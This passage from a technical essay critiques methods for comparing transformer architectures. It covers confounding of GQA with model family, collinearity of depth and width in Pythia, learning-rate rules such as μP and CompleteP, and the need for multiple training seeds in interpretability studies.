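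The paper's claim that GQA circuits are more stable has a similar weakness. Venkatesh compared the facts that each model knows with the facts that all three models in its family know, and found that the important heads changed in Pythia but not in Qwen. However, the two sets of facts are much more alike for Qwen. The 230 facts shared by the Qwen models make up between 70% and 86% of what each model knows, while the 84 shared by the Pythia models make up only 32% of what the 1.4B model knows and 24% of what the 6.9B model knows. In Pythia-160M, the one MHA model with nearly the same facts in both conditions (92% overlap), the number of important heads was stable at 135.

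### A second study with the opposite result

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, seem to have found the reverse, with single heads mattering more in MHA models than in GQA models. Their paper is mainly about whether language models that represent their inputs similarly also reason similarly. In one experiment, they tested six instruction-tuned models on 30 problems that the models had answered correctly. They zeroed the output of one attention head at a time, at three depths in each model, and counted how many answers changed. The table shows the result for the most influential head in each model.

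| Model | Attention, as labelled | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MHA | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | MHA | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | MHA | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MHA | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GQA | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GQA | 20.0% |

The labels for the two Qwen models are wrong. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, every dense model in the family uses GQA, and these two have 12 and 16 query heads per layer but only two key/value heads. With the labels corrected, the GQA models range from 20% to 63% and average 37%, while the two remaining MHA models average 45%. The gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 8, or about two and a half problems out of 30. The label for the first Gemma model is doubtful too, because the two-billion-parameter version has a single key/value head per layer. If that label is also wrong, SmolLM2 is the only MHA model, and its result is well inside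 the range of the others.

The two studies therefore don't conflict. They also use different measures. Usama and Chang silenced one query head at a time on reasoning problems, while Venkatesh removed shared key/value heads to find how many removals would break performance on a simple task. Where the studies overlap, their findings are roughly consistent, with Qwen2.5-1.5B depending heavily on very few heads in both. The other GQA models that Usama and Chang tested, from Google and Meta, depend much less on single heads. The concentration may therefore be a trait of Qwen2.5 rather than of GQA, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 30 problems and three depths per model.

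### Partial confounding within one family

Comparing models from a single family such as Pythia avoids many of these difficulties, but depth and width remain partially confounded because they mostly increase together. Such correlated predictors are called collinear, and the degree of collinearity can be calculated from the configurations that Biderman and colleagues published.

| Model | Layers | Width | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Share of the information on depth |
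|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 10.0 | 23% |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 6.0 | under 1% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 47% |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 1.2 | 2% |

Suppose a researcher measures some response on all eight models, such as the strength of the best induction head, and wants to know what each doubling of depth or width adds. The usual approach is to fit the equation

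$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_L \log_2 L + \beta_d \log_2 d + \varepsilon$$

where *L* is depth and *d* is width. Let $S_{LL}$ be the sum of squared deviations of log depth from its average, $S_{dd}$ the same for log width, and $S_{Ld}$ the sum of the products of the two deviations. For Pythia these are 5.44, 9.46 and 6.26, so the correlation between log depth and log width is

$$r = \frac{S_{Ld}}{\sqrt{S_{LL}\,S_{dd}}} = \frac{6.26}{\sqrt{5.44 \times 9.46}} \approx 0.87$$

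If chance variation in the response has variance *σ*², the variance of the estimated depth effect is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_L) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S_{LL}} \times \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

The second factor is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when depth and width are uncorrelated. For Pythia it is 1/(1 − 0.76), or about 4.2, so the uncertainty in the depth effect is about twice as large as in a set with the same spread of depths but no correlation. The same precision would take about four times as many runs. The factor grows without limit as *r* approaches 1, and it is infinite under complete confounding, as with attention type and family in Venkatesh's study.

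Leaving width out of the equation doesn't help, because the estimate for depth then includes the width effect multiplied by 6.26/5.44. If only width mattered, and each doubling of it added one unit to the response, the researcher would conclude that each doubling of depth adds 1.15 units. Omitting a relevant variable biases the estimate rather than just making it imprecise, as collinearity does, and more careful measurement doesn't remove the bias.

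The last column of the table shows each model's share of the information about depth. A model helps to separate depth from width only if its depth is unusual for its width, and its share is proportional to the square of that discrepancy. Nearly half the information comes from the 410M model, which has 24 layers at a width of only 1,024, so an unlucky seed for that model could distort the estimate. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.95 and the inflation factor to 9.9.

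Learning rate adds to the problem, because the larger Pythia models were trained with lower learning rates. Log learning rate has a correlation of −0.97 with log depth and −0.96 with log width. Adding it to the equation to account for its possible effect on the response raises the inflation factor for depth from 4.2 to about 37. Eight models are then too few to learn much about the effect of depth.

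### Adjusting for differences across 92 models

If eight models are too few, a larger and more varied collection might be enough. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried this with 92 language models, nearly all of them public, with up to 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded architectural features, the composition of its training text, and characteristics of the text it generates without a prompt. They fitted a regression based on decision trees to predict each model's scores on standard benchmarks.

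Adding these features to parameter count and number of training tokens reduced prediction error by 3% to 28%. Most of the influential features described the data or the model's scale. Other architectural choices had minor effects, though normalisation and position encoding made a difference on some benchmarks.

In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues compared models with each type of attention to all the other models in the pool, adjusting for parameter count and training tokens and correcting for publication bias. GQA models scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 0.6 to 6.3). Models with full attention, Liu and colleagues' term for ordinary attention without sharing, scored 1.1 points higher than the rest (0.2 to 2.0). Neither figure estimates the difference between GQA and MHA, because the comparison group changes each time and includes models with multi-query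 attention or attention limited to nearby tokens. Both figures also measure benchmark accuracy, which may be unrelated to how concentrated a circuit is.

Regression adjustment can correct for partial confounding by recorded causes. For example, Qwen2.5 was trained on far more tokens than Pythia, and a regression can estimate the effect of that difference from a pool in which token counts vary among both MHA and GQA models. This requires enough models that break the usual pattern, such as MHA models with very long training. Without them, the regression has to extrapolate.

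Statistical adjustment cannot correct for causes that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues mention optimisation details as one gap in their data, and their data categories, such as the percentage of web text, don't capture how well a company filtered that text. Release date is a particular problem for grouped-query attention (GQA). Researchers introduced it in 2023, so the older models in the pool lack it, and models that have it tend to include other improvements made since then. Developers are also more likely to release models that turn out well, so a pool of released models underrepresents designs that turned out badly.

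The 92 models are not 92 independent observations, because seventeen of them are Pythias, which share an attention type, a tokenizer and nearly every other design choice. When two features carry the same information, a decision tree can split on either, so a feature's importance in the prediction is poor evidence that it is the cause.

Liu and colleagues state that their analysis is observational and that causal claims need experiments. They ran a few, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text while keeping all other settings identical. The results largely supported what the regression had suggested about code and web text. But all of these models had the same architecture, so the GQA estimate remains untested.

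### Arguments for crediting GQA anyway

The trends within each family support Venkatesh's conclusion only by giving good evidence against size as the explanation for the gap between the families. Qwen's induction circuit breaks after two to six ablations across a fourteenfold range of sizes, while Pythia's becomes more spread out as the model grows, and Qwen2.5-7B needs fewer ablations than Pythia-1.4B. These trends are not evidence about attention type, which never changes within either family. One trend also shows that something other than GQA matters. When all attention in layer 0 is removed, Qwen2.5-0.5B loses 36% of its accuracy on facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B loses 97%, yet both have GQA with two key/value heads per layer.

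A trend that follows the degree of sharing would be more promising. *RefineKV* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-7B has seven query heads per key/value head, while Llama-3.1-8B has four, so "GQA" covers several degrees of sharing. Across the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the number ranges from five to eight. If circuits became steadily more concentrated as sharing increased, that would support Venkatesh's explanation, although the sizes also differ in depth and width, and none has unshared key/value heads.

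*ProxyAttn* (2025) found that one attention head could stand in for all 32 in a Llama model when selecting the important parts of a long prompt, whereas a Qwen model needed about four. The paper suggests that Qwen's higher degree of sharing may be responsible, but presents this only as a hypothesis, and a comparison of two model families cannot support a stronger claim.

Venkatesh also offers a plausible mechanism, in which a shared key/value head forms a bottleneck that MHA doesn't have. But this would be true of any GQA network, including one with random weights. It explains why removing a key/value head does a lot of damage, but not why training would gather a circuit into fewer heads. In the smeared-key experiment, Olsson and colleagues also began with a plausible mechanism, but they then built it into new models to see whether in-context learning followed.

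Adding more families would improve the comparison. If the family is the unit of analysis, Venkatesh has only two observations, and one family was bound to look more concentrated than the other. With three MHA families and three GQA families, the probability that all the GQA families would rank as more concentrated by chance is 1 in 20, and with four of each it is 1 in 70. A larger sample makes coincidence less likely but does not rule out common causes. Recent model families tend to have GQA, RMSNorm, gated MLPs and trillions of training tokens, so ten families in which these features occur together may be no more informative than two. The most useful additions would be families that combine MHA with an otherwise modern design.

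### A matched training experiment

Training the same model with and without GQA would settle the question directly. The configuration Liu and colleagues used for their own runs would be a convenient starting point. It has 14 layers, a width of 1,536, an MLP width of 4,128, and 12 query heads with 12 key/value heads. Reducing the key/value heads to two gives six query heads per key/value head, the same as in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both versions would learn from the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and optimiser settings.

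Even replacing only multi-head attention (MHA) with grouped-query attention (GQA) changes the model's size, because the smaller key and value matrices remove about 55 million parameters, or 12% of the model. A third version could use GQA and restore the parameter count by widening the MLP to about 4,980. If both GQA versions behaved differently from the MHA version in the same way, the lost parameters would not explain the difference.

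The researchers would then have to measure all the models alike, using identical prompts. They would first silence one query head at a time by setting its output to zero, which is possible in both kinds of model. They would then repeat the test with larger units, removing a whole key/value head in the GQA models and a group of six query heads in the MHA models. The possible results have different meanings:

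- If the GQA models need fewer ablations even when the unit is a single query head, training with shared keys and values concentrates the circuit.
- If a difference appears only when a key/value head counts as one ablation and a query head in MHA also counts as one, it comes from the way of counting.
- If there is no difference on any measure, the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5 probably comes from their training text or another part of their design.

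Each of Liu and colleagues' runs trained on 10 billion tokens and took about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 48 chip-hours. Three versions with five seeds each would need about 720 chip-hours. Ten billion tokens is probably enough to study induction, since the previous-token heads that Trott tracked in Pythia appeared after about two billion. Studying indirect objects and factual recall may require much more training. At Pythia's 300 billion tokens, the same 15 runs would take about 21,600 chip-hours.

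The effect of GQA might depend on the training corpus. Qwen's 18 trillion training tokens are not public, so nobody outside Alibaba can repeat its training exactly. But the researchers could train all three versions on the Pile and again on a recent open corpus, and check whether GQA has the same effect with both.

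## What it means to change depth or width alone

In the matched experiment just described, replacing MHA with GQA also removes 12% of the model's parameters. This problem is larger for depth and width, because together they largely determine the parameter count. A researcher cannot change either one while keeping everything else fixed, so "the effect of width" has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies what was held fixed.

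### The parameter identity

In a standard transformer of width *d*, the attention block has four *d* × *d* matrices. The MLP usually has two matrices of size *d* × 4*d*, so each layer has 4*d*² + 8*d*² = 12*d*² weights. Outside its vocabulary tables, a model with *L* layers therefore has about

$$N = 12Ld^2$$

parameters. For Sengupta's baseline, with 8 layers and a width of 512, this gives 25.2 million, 2% less than the exact count. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

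$$\log N = \log 12 + \log L + 2\log d$$

Any two of these quantities fix the third, so no design can vary all three independently. Suppose a researcher tries anyway and fits an equation with a separate effect for each:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_L \log_2 L + \beta_d \log_2 d + \beta_N \log_2 N$$

Substituting the identity for log *N* gives

$$y = (\beta_0 + \beta_N \log_2 12) + (\beta_L + \beta_N)\log_2 L + (\beta_d + 2\beta_N)\log_2 d$$

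Only the sums in brackets affect the predictions. If $\beta_N$ rises by 1 while $\beta_L$ falls by 1 and $\beta_d$ falls by 2, the constant can absorb the rest and every prediction stays the same. Attention type and model family were just as confounded in Venkatesh's study, but a researcher could separate them by training new models. Here, training more standard transformers cannot show whether a behaviour comes from a model's width or from the parameters that the width adds.

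Width usually equals the number of heads times the head dimension, so doubling the width usually means doubling one of them too. Pico's heads get larger as its models get wider. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train deep transformers, keeps the head dimension at 64, so its wider models have more heads. Both teams could report an effect of width, although they changed different things along with it. Designers can break this convention, as Trinity Mini's did, but the attention matrices then change size too. If a team's training code computes width from depth by a fixed rule, the team cannot separate those two properties either.

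### What stays fixed when width doubles

The effect of doubling width depends on whether depth or parameter count is held fixed, and both answers can be correct for the same networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of depth adds 4 points to some interpretability score, each doubling of width adds 2, and the effects are additive. At fixed depth, doubling the width adds 2 points. But doubling the width also quadruples *d*², so keeping the parameter count fixed means cutting depth to a quarter, say from 16 layers to 4. Those two halvings of depth subtract 8 points, for a net change of 2 − 8 = −6.

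In general, the effect of doubling width at a fixed parameter count is $\beta_d - 2\beta_L$, where both coefficients now come from an equation containing only depth and width. The effect of doubling depth, again at a fixed parameter count, is $\beta_L - \beta_d/2$, or 3 points here. A researcher who trains a grid of depths and widths therefore doesn't have to choose a definition beforehand. They can estimate both coefficients from the grid and use them to calculate either kind of effect, as long as the effects are additive and the shapes in question lie inside the grid.

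| Held fixed | What else changes when width doubles | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and training tokens | parameters and compute roughly quadruple | What happens to this network if its vectors are longer? |
| Parameters | depth falls to a quarter | How should a model of a given size divide its weights? |
| Training compute | depth or training tokens fall to about a quarter | Which model is best for a given number of operations? |
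| Training time | depends on the chips and software | Which model can a lab train in a week? |
| Loss | the better model stops training earlier | Does width matter beyond improving prediction? |

Equal parameters and equal tokens mean nearly equal compute, but not exactly. Attention compares each token with earlier ones, and this work doesn't show in the parameter count. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, use an existing formula for the operations per token in a forward pass:

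$$C = 2N + 2L\,n\,d$$

*n* is the length of the text in tokens. With *N* = 12*Ld*², the second term is *n*/(12*d*) times the first. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the second term adds 33% at a width of 512 and 4% at a width of 4,096, so a deep, narrow model takes more compute to run than a shallow, wide one of the same size.

Depth also slows training, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. Petty and colleagues found that, at equal parameter counts, the time per training step grew linearly with depth. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80. Their deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations but took significantly longer to train with typical open-source software. A lab that budgets by operations could therefore choose a deeper model than one that budgets by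 chip-hours.

A comparison used to test a claim about a mechanism should preserve whatever the mechanism is known to need. For example, doubling the width of a four-layer model at a fixed parameter count leaves only one layer, and ordinary one-layer transformers have no induction heads. Widening the model this way would eliminate its induction heads, but the cause would be the lost layers rather than the added width.

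### Ways around the identity

The identity assumes an MLP width of 4*d*, and Petty and colleagues used this to vary depth without changing either *d* or the parameter count. They added layers and narrowed the MLPs to pay for them. Starting from $L_0$ layers and the usual MLP width, the width that keeps the total constant is

$$d_{\text{ff}} = 6d\,\frac{L_0}{L} - 2d$$

Doubling the number of layers shrinks the MLP width from 4*d* to *d*, and tripling it leaves no MLP at all.

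The model families had 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, with five runs per model for the main comparisons. Single-layer models had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 1.59 to 1.99 times that of the best model in their family. The best depths were 5, 12 and 24 layers, respectively. Performance got worse in deeper models, roughly from the point where the MLP became narrower than *d*. The narrow MLPs may well have caused this decline, so it is poor evidence that too many layers do harm.

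Petty and colleagues mainly asked whether depth helps a model combine familiar parts in new ways, for example by interpreting "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after further training in which it appeared only as a subject. Deeper models were better at this, with most of the gain coming from the first few layers. But deeper models also predict text better in general, so the researchers repeated the comparison at equal loss, using a checkpoint of each deeper model whose perplexity matched the final perplexity of a shallower one. The deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers. This check is useful, but it rests on one run per condition, and matching the loss meant that the deeper models had seen less text.

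Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, separated width from parameter count in image classifiers. They widened a network and kept randomly chosen weights at zero throughout training, so the number of trainable weights stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, for an 18-layer network.

| Width | All connections kept | Weights | Connections removed at random | Weights |
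|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.0% | 11.7M | – | – |
| 128 | 70.2% | 45.7M | 70.0% | 11.7M |
| 256 | 71.9% | 180.6M | 70.5% | 11.7M |

Doubling the width with four times the weights gained 2.2 points, and doubling it with no extra weights gained 2.0. Quadrupling the width gained 3.9 and 2.5 points respectively. So in these networks, most of the benefit of moderate widening doesn't require extra weights. Golubeva and colleagues also tried replacing each weight matrix with a product of two smaller ones, but rejected this as a control because it lowered accuracy even before widening.

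Sparse connections add a term to the identity, so width can change while depth and parameter count stay fixed. If a transformer kept only a share *c* of its connections, it would have *N* = 12*cLd*² parameters, and *c* would have to fall to a quarter of its previous value with each doubling of width. Width would then be separate from parameter count but confounded with sparsity. Golubeva and colleagues reasonably chose the removed weights at random to limit the influence of sparsity, but they could not eliminate it. Petty and colleagues mention another possibility, applying a single layer's weights repeatedly. Depth then adds no stored parameters, but the layers can no longer learn different weights, and each repetition still requires compute.

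A researcher can avoid the trade by studying how width is distributed rather than how much of it there is. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) compares eleven rules for dividing MLP width among the layers of models with about 128 or 256 million parameters. At each size, the total parameter count, number of tokens and optimiser settings are the same for every rule. However, one control that reverses the order of the allocation also changes how the rule is calculated, so the paper acknowledges that this control cannot isolate the effect of the order.

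### The Depth Delusion

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, claim that beyond a critical depth, extra layers make a language model worse. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. In one comparison they kept the width at 512, so the parameter count grew with depth:

| Layers | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58M | 3.945 |
| 4 | 64M | 3.793 |
| 8 | 77M | 3.543 |
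| 12 | 90M | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102M | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127M | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153M | 3.441 |

In another they kept the size near 1.1 billion parameters, so the deeper models were narrower:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 1,206M | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 1,109M | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 1,075M | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 1,138M | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 1,112M | 2.978 |

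A penalty for extra depth at fixed width would be the more surprising finding. A 24-layer network can compute anything that a 16-layer network of the same width can, since eight of its layers could learn to add nothing. If its loss is higher, the cause must be in how it trained. But the evidence for such a penalty is weak. The 24-layer model is 0.033 nats worse than the 16-layer model, but the 32-layer model is only 0.006 worse, and each architecture had one run. Other results in the same study are about as irregular. Nobody proposes that width is harmful, yet the two-layer model with a width of 1,536 has a higher loss (3.558) than the one with a width of 1,024 (3.542).

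The results at a fixed size are more convincing. Loss hardly changes between 12 and 48 layers, but at 80 layers it is 0.157 above the best value. The largest models show a similar gap of 0.119 between 64 and 32 layers, although the 64-layer model had 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less compute. An appendix gives different widths for many of these runs, but the parameter identity rules them out. For example, a model with 24 layers and a width of 2,896 would have at least 2.4 billion parameters, but the appendix lists 1.03 billion.

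The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ for all 30 models. Fahim and Karim report one small test of other rates, at 16 layers. The loss was 3.11 at 1 × 10⁻⁴, 3.05 at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.15 at 6 × 10⁻⁴. The shared rate was therefore the best of the three for 16 layers, which was also the best depth at width 512. The other two rates raised the loss by 0.06 and 0.10 nats, two or three times the supposed penalty for going from 16 layers to 24. If 24-layer models train better at a lower rate, that alone could account for the penalty.

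Fahim and Karim also derive a rule for growing models, in which the best width rises much faster with compute than the best depth. The derivation assumes that the model is below its critical depth, where loss depends on depth and width only through *N*. All shapes with the same *N* then have the same loss, so the two equations meant to give the best depth and the best width are the same equation and can't determine both. The rule may still be true, but it doesn't follow from this argument.

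Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion from 152 shapes at twelve fixed sizes between 0.3 and 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grows 2.9 times and the best width 1.9 times when the parameter count grows tenfold, whereas Fahim and Karim's exponents imply 1.4 and 2.7. Their best shape at 50 million parameters had 40 layers. Their models are very small and process text one byte at a time. Each head has a dimension of only four, so the number of heads changes with width, and they adjusted the MLP width to match the target parameter counts. They acknowledge that they did not match compute or do the separate tuning that different depths may need. Neither rule is safe to rely on until someone compares the two size ranges with properly tuned models.

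### Learning rates and other nuisance settings

A nuisance setting is one that every run needs but that the researcher doesn't want to study. Learning rate is the most troublesome, because its best value depends on the architecture. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025), which trains networks to predict the light of stars, reports that the best rate under conventional settings fell from about 3 × 10⁻³ at a width of 64 to 4 × 10⁻⁴ at a width of 512, although it also calls this a drop of about 3.2 times, which doesn't fit those numbers. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) finds that in image networks the best rate falls with depth as $L^{-3/2}$, so doubling the depth divides it by about 2.8. The exponent may well differ for transformers, but using a single rate for all depths would be a poor default for them too.

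If all the architectures share one learning rate, that rate may suit some much better than others. Tuning the rate for each architecture removes this unfairness, but trying five rates each takes five times as many runs. With tuning, the experiment measures the effect of an architecture together with its best learning rate, which is usually what engineers want. This is less satisfactory for interpretability, because the team would normally choose the rate that gives the lowest loss, and the rate may itself affect how strongly a head or feature develops. A difference in induction scores between two tuned models could then come partly from their learning rates.

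Setting the learning rate by a rule takes less compute than retuning it at each width. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) sets the maximum learning rate from the parameter count so that the results reflect model size alone. The rule came from tests at several widths, with three random starts at each.

The best-known rule for changing width is the maximal update parameterization, or μP. In a wider layer, each output is a sum over more inputs, so a training step that changes each weight by the same amount changes the output more. μP therefore halves the learning rate of the hidden layers when width doubles, and also adjusts the scale of the initial weights and the final output. A learning rate tuned on a narrow model then stays close to the best one for a wide model.

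Depth needs a further correction. Each block adds its output to the vector passing through the network, and Dey and colleagues tested rules that scale this addition according to the number of layers:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector entering block *ℓ* and $F_\ell$ is what the block computes. They compared *α* = 0.5 and *α* = 1 with μP, which leaves the addition unscaled. When they trained models of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each, the best learning rate stayed about the same at every depth only with *α* = 1, which they call CompleteP. The table gives the loss of two model shapes with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

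| Rule | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Penalty for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| *α* = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| CompleteP (*α* = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

Switching from μP to CompleteP nearly halves the penalty for the deeper shape, so much of what looked like an effect of architecture was an effect of the training rule. Some penalty remains with CompleteP, as one would expect if very narrow models really are worse. It is much smaller than the penalty in *The Depth Delusion*, even though the shape is more extreme. Dey and colleagues' deeper model, with a width less than five times its depth, has a loss 1.9% above their better one. Fahim and Karim's 80-layer model, with a width nearly thirteen times its depth, has a loss 5.6% above their best. The two studies differ in other ways, including how the models represent position, but the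 contrast makes it likely that an unsuitable learning rate explains part of the larger penalty.

One finding by Dey and colleagues favours Fahim and Karim. Models become less sensitive to the learning rate when they train on more tokens per parameter, and the 16-layer model of width 512 trained on about 63. A test at 24 layers would show whether 63 was enough.

Transfer rules don't solve the problem. In *Gemstones*, McLeish and colleagues also used a rule meant to work across shapes, but Dey and colleagues argue that it handicaps deep models. If so, *Gemstones* understates the benefit of depth. McLeish and colleagues also retrained every model at half the learning rate for 100 billion tokens, which noticeably changed their estimates of the best model size for a given amount of compute. Repeating an experiment at a second learning rate is a useful check when estimating architectural effects.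 If an effect keeps its sign and rough size, the choice of learning rate is probably not responsible.

### Whether depth is one intervention

Going from 16 to 32 layers under CompleteP halves the contribution of every block, including those that were already there, whereas under μP the old blocks keep their scale. Doubling the depth is therefore a different intervention under each rule, and can have different effects.

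Something similar may happen during training without any such rule. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) describe three things that extra layers might do: build more abstract features out of simpler ones, follow a smooth path in finer steps, or make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel when added up. To find out which, they measured how far each layer of a trained model turns a token's vector. In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens turned by similar small angles throughout the middle layers. Across the Pythia models, the average angle in those layers was roughly proportional to 1/*L*. Changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which counts against a smooth path, and experiments with small artificial networks led them to favour the third possibility, averaging.

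The deeper Pythia models are also mostly wider, so width could account for some of the shrinkage in the angles. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the two better in their analysis of loss, where they fitted separate terms for width and depth to about 200 results from Chinchilla, an earlier family of models that vary more in shape. The depth term fell roughly in proportion to 1/*L*, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. If the exponent is 1 and the depth term is *a*/*L*, going from 2 layers to 4 lowers the loss by *a*/4, while going from 32 to 64 lowers it by *a*/64, one sixteenth as much. The invented example above would describe such a curve badly because it assumes the same 4 points for every doubling.

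The starting depth can affect what kind of change added layers make, as well as how large it is. Going from one layer to two lets an attention head use the output of a head in an earlier layer, which makes induction heads possible. Going from 24 layers to 32 adds more places where heads could combine in this way, but on the averaging account, most of the new layers refine an estimate the model already has. Finding no effect of depth between 24 and 32 layers therefore gives no evidence about whether induction heads need a second layer.

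"Depth" is therefore too vague to be an experimental factor on its own. A usable description would specify that the experiment compares 4 layers with 8, at a width of 512 with eight heads and an MLP width of 2,048, trained on the same tokens with learning rates set by CompleteP. Another team could repeat that experiment, or change one part of the description and see whether the effect remains. If the effect also appears when the deeper model has narrower MLPs to keep the parameter count constant, and under a different learning-rate rule, the researcher has much better grounds for attributing it to the number of layers.

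## Random seeds, replication and measures that compare across architectures

Suppose a team trains one model with 4 layers and one with 8, keeps every other specified setting fixed, and finds that the deeper model scores 6 points higher on some interpretability measure. Two 4-layer models with different seeds would also get different scores. The team can't tell whether 6 points is a lot without knowing how large that difference usually is, and it can't learn this from one model per architecture.

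Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact and a procedure. A trained model is an artifact, and measuring it supports claims about that one model. A claim about an architecture concerns the procedure, meaning what a given design, dataset and training method tend to produce. To study the procedure, they trained BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders.

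### More prompts do not replace more seeds

An architecture's measured score varies by chance for at least two reasons. Models trained with different seeds really do differ, with a standard deviation *s*. Each model's score is also an average over a sample of prompts, and results on single prompts vary with a standard deviation *e*. If the team trains *n* seeds and tests each model on *m* prompts, the variance of the architecture's mean score is

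$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{e^2}{nm}$$

The table works this out for invented values, *s* = 4 points and *e* = 20 points.

| Seeds | Prompts per model | Variance from seeds | Variance from prompts | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 16 | 0.80 | 16.80 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 16 | 0.08 | 16.08 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 3.36 | 1.8 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the variance, because the first term doesn't contain *m*. With these values, the seed contributes more variance than the prompts once *m* exceeds $e^2/s^2$ = 25.

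The unit of replication is the training run, because the team sets the architecture once per run. Treating 500 prompts as 500 observations of the architecture gives a standard error of 20/√500, or 0.9 points, when the correct value is 4.1. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, or false replication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. Heads and neurons are not separate units either, so a test that compares the 144 heads of one model with the 144 heads of another still has only one run on each side.

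Suppose two architectures don't differ, and a team trains one seed of each and tests both on 500 prompts. A standard test that ignores variation between seeds will report a difference at the 5% level about 67% of the time. A larger test set makes this false finding more likely, and with 5,000 prompts it occurs about 89% of the time. The team would need about 17 seeds per architecture to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

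The formula assumes that each model gets a fresh sample of prompts. Usually all models get the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the others too, so adding seeds doesn't average out this shared difficulty. In the extreme case where all the variation between prompts is shared, five seeds with 500 prompts give a variance of 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0 instead of 3.36. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced with their models, accounts for variation from both seeds and test examples. It repeatedly draws random samples of both with replacement and recomputes the mean to see how much it varies.

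They recommend an unpaired analysis for comparisons between architectures. Using the same seed doesn't give a 4-layer and an 8-layer network the same initial weights, so there is little reason to pair their runs.

### A study with 270 runs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) replicated their architectures well in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, an interpretability study in which they trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after its opening partner. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could reach perfect accuracy with either one.

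Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as ")(", to see which rule it had learned. A model that only counts brackets wrongly accepts every string and scores 0%, while one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%.

They varied three settings and trained every combination:

- depth, at 1, 2 or 3 layers;
- attention heads per layer, at 2 or 4, with the width fixed at 64;
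- weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, at 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five initialisation seeds with three data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation strings but behaved very differently on the test strings.

| Layers | Runs | Scored exactly 0% | Judged by the first symbol (about 55%) | Scored 90% or more |
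|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The 18 one-layer models in the fourth column accepted a test string if it began with an opening parenthesis, although they didn't rely on this shortcut for ordinary strings. Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than something in between. This is clearest for the one-layer models. Most of the two- and three-layer models score between 0% and 90%, so accuracy alone doesn't separate them into clear groups.

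To test whether the number of heads mattered, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It suits these data because it doesn't assume scores cluster around an average. The number of heads made no significant difference at any depth, with 45 runs in each group. This rules out a large, consistent effect of head count but not a modest one. Doubling the heads at a fixed width also halves the size of each head, so the result applies only to the two changes together.

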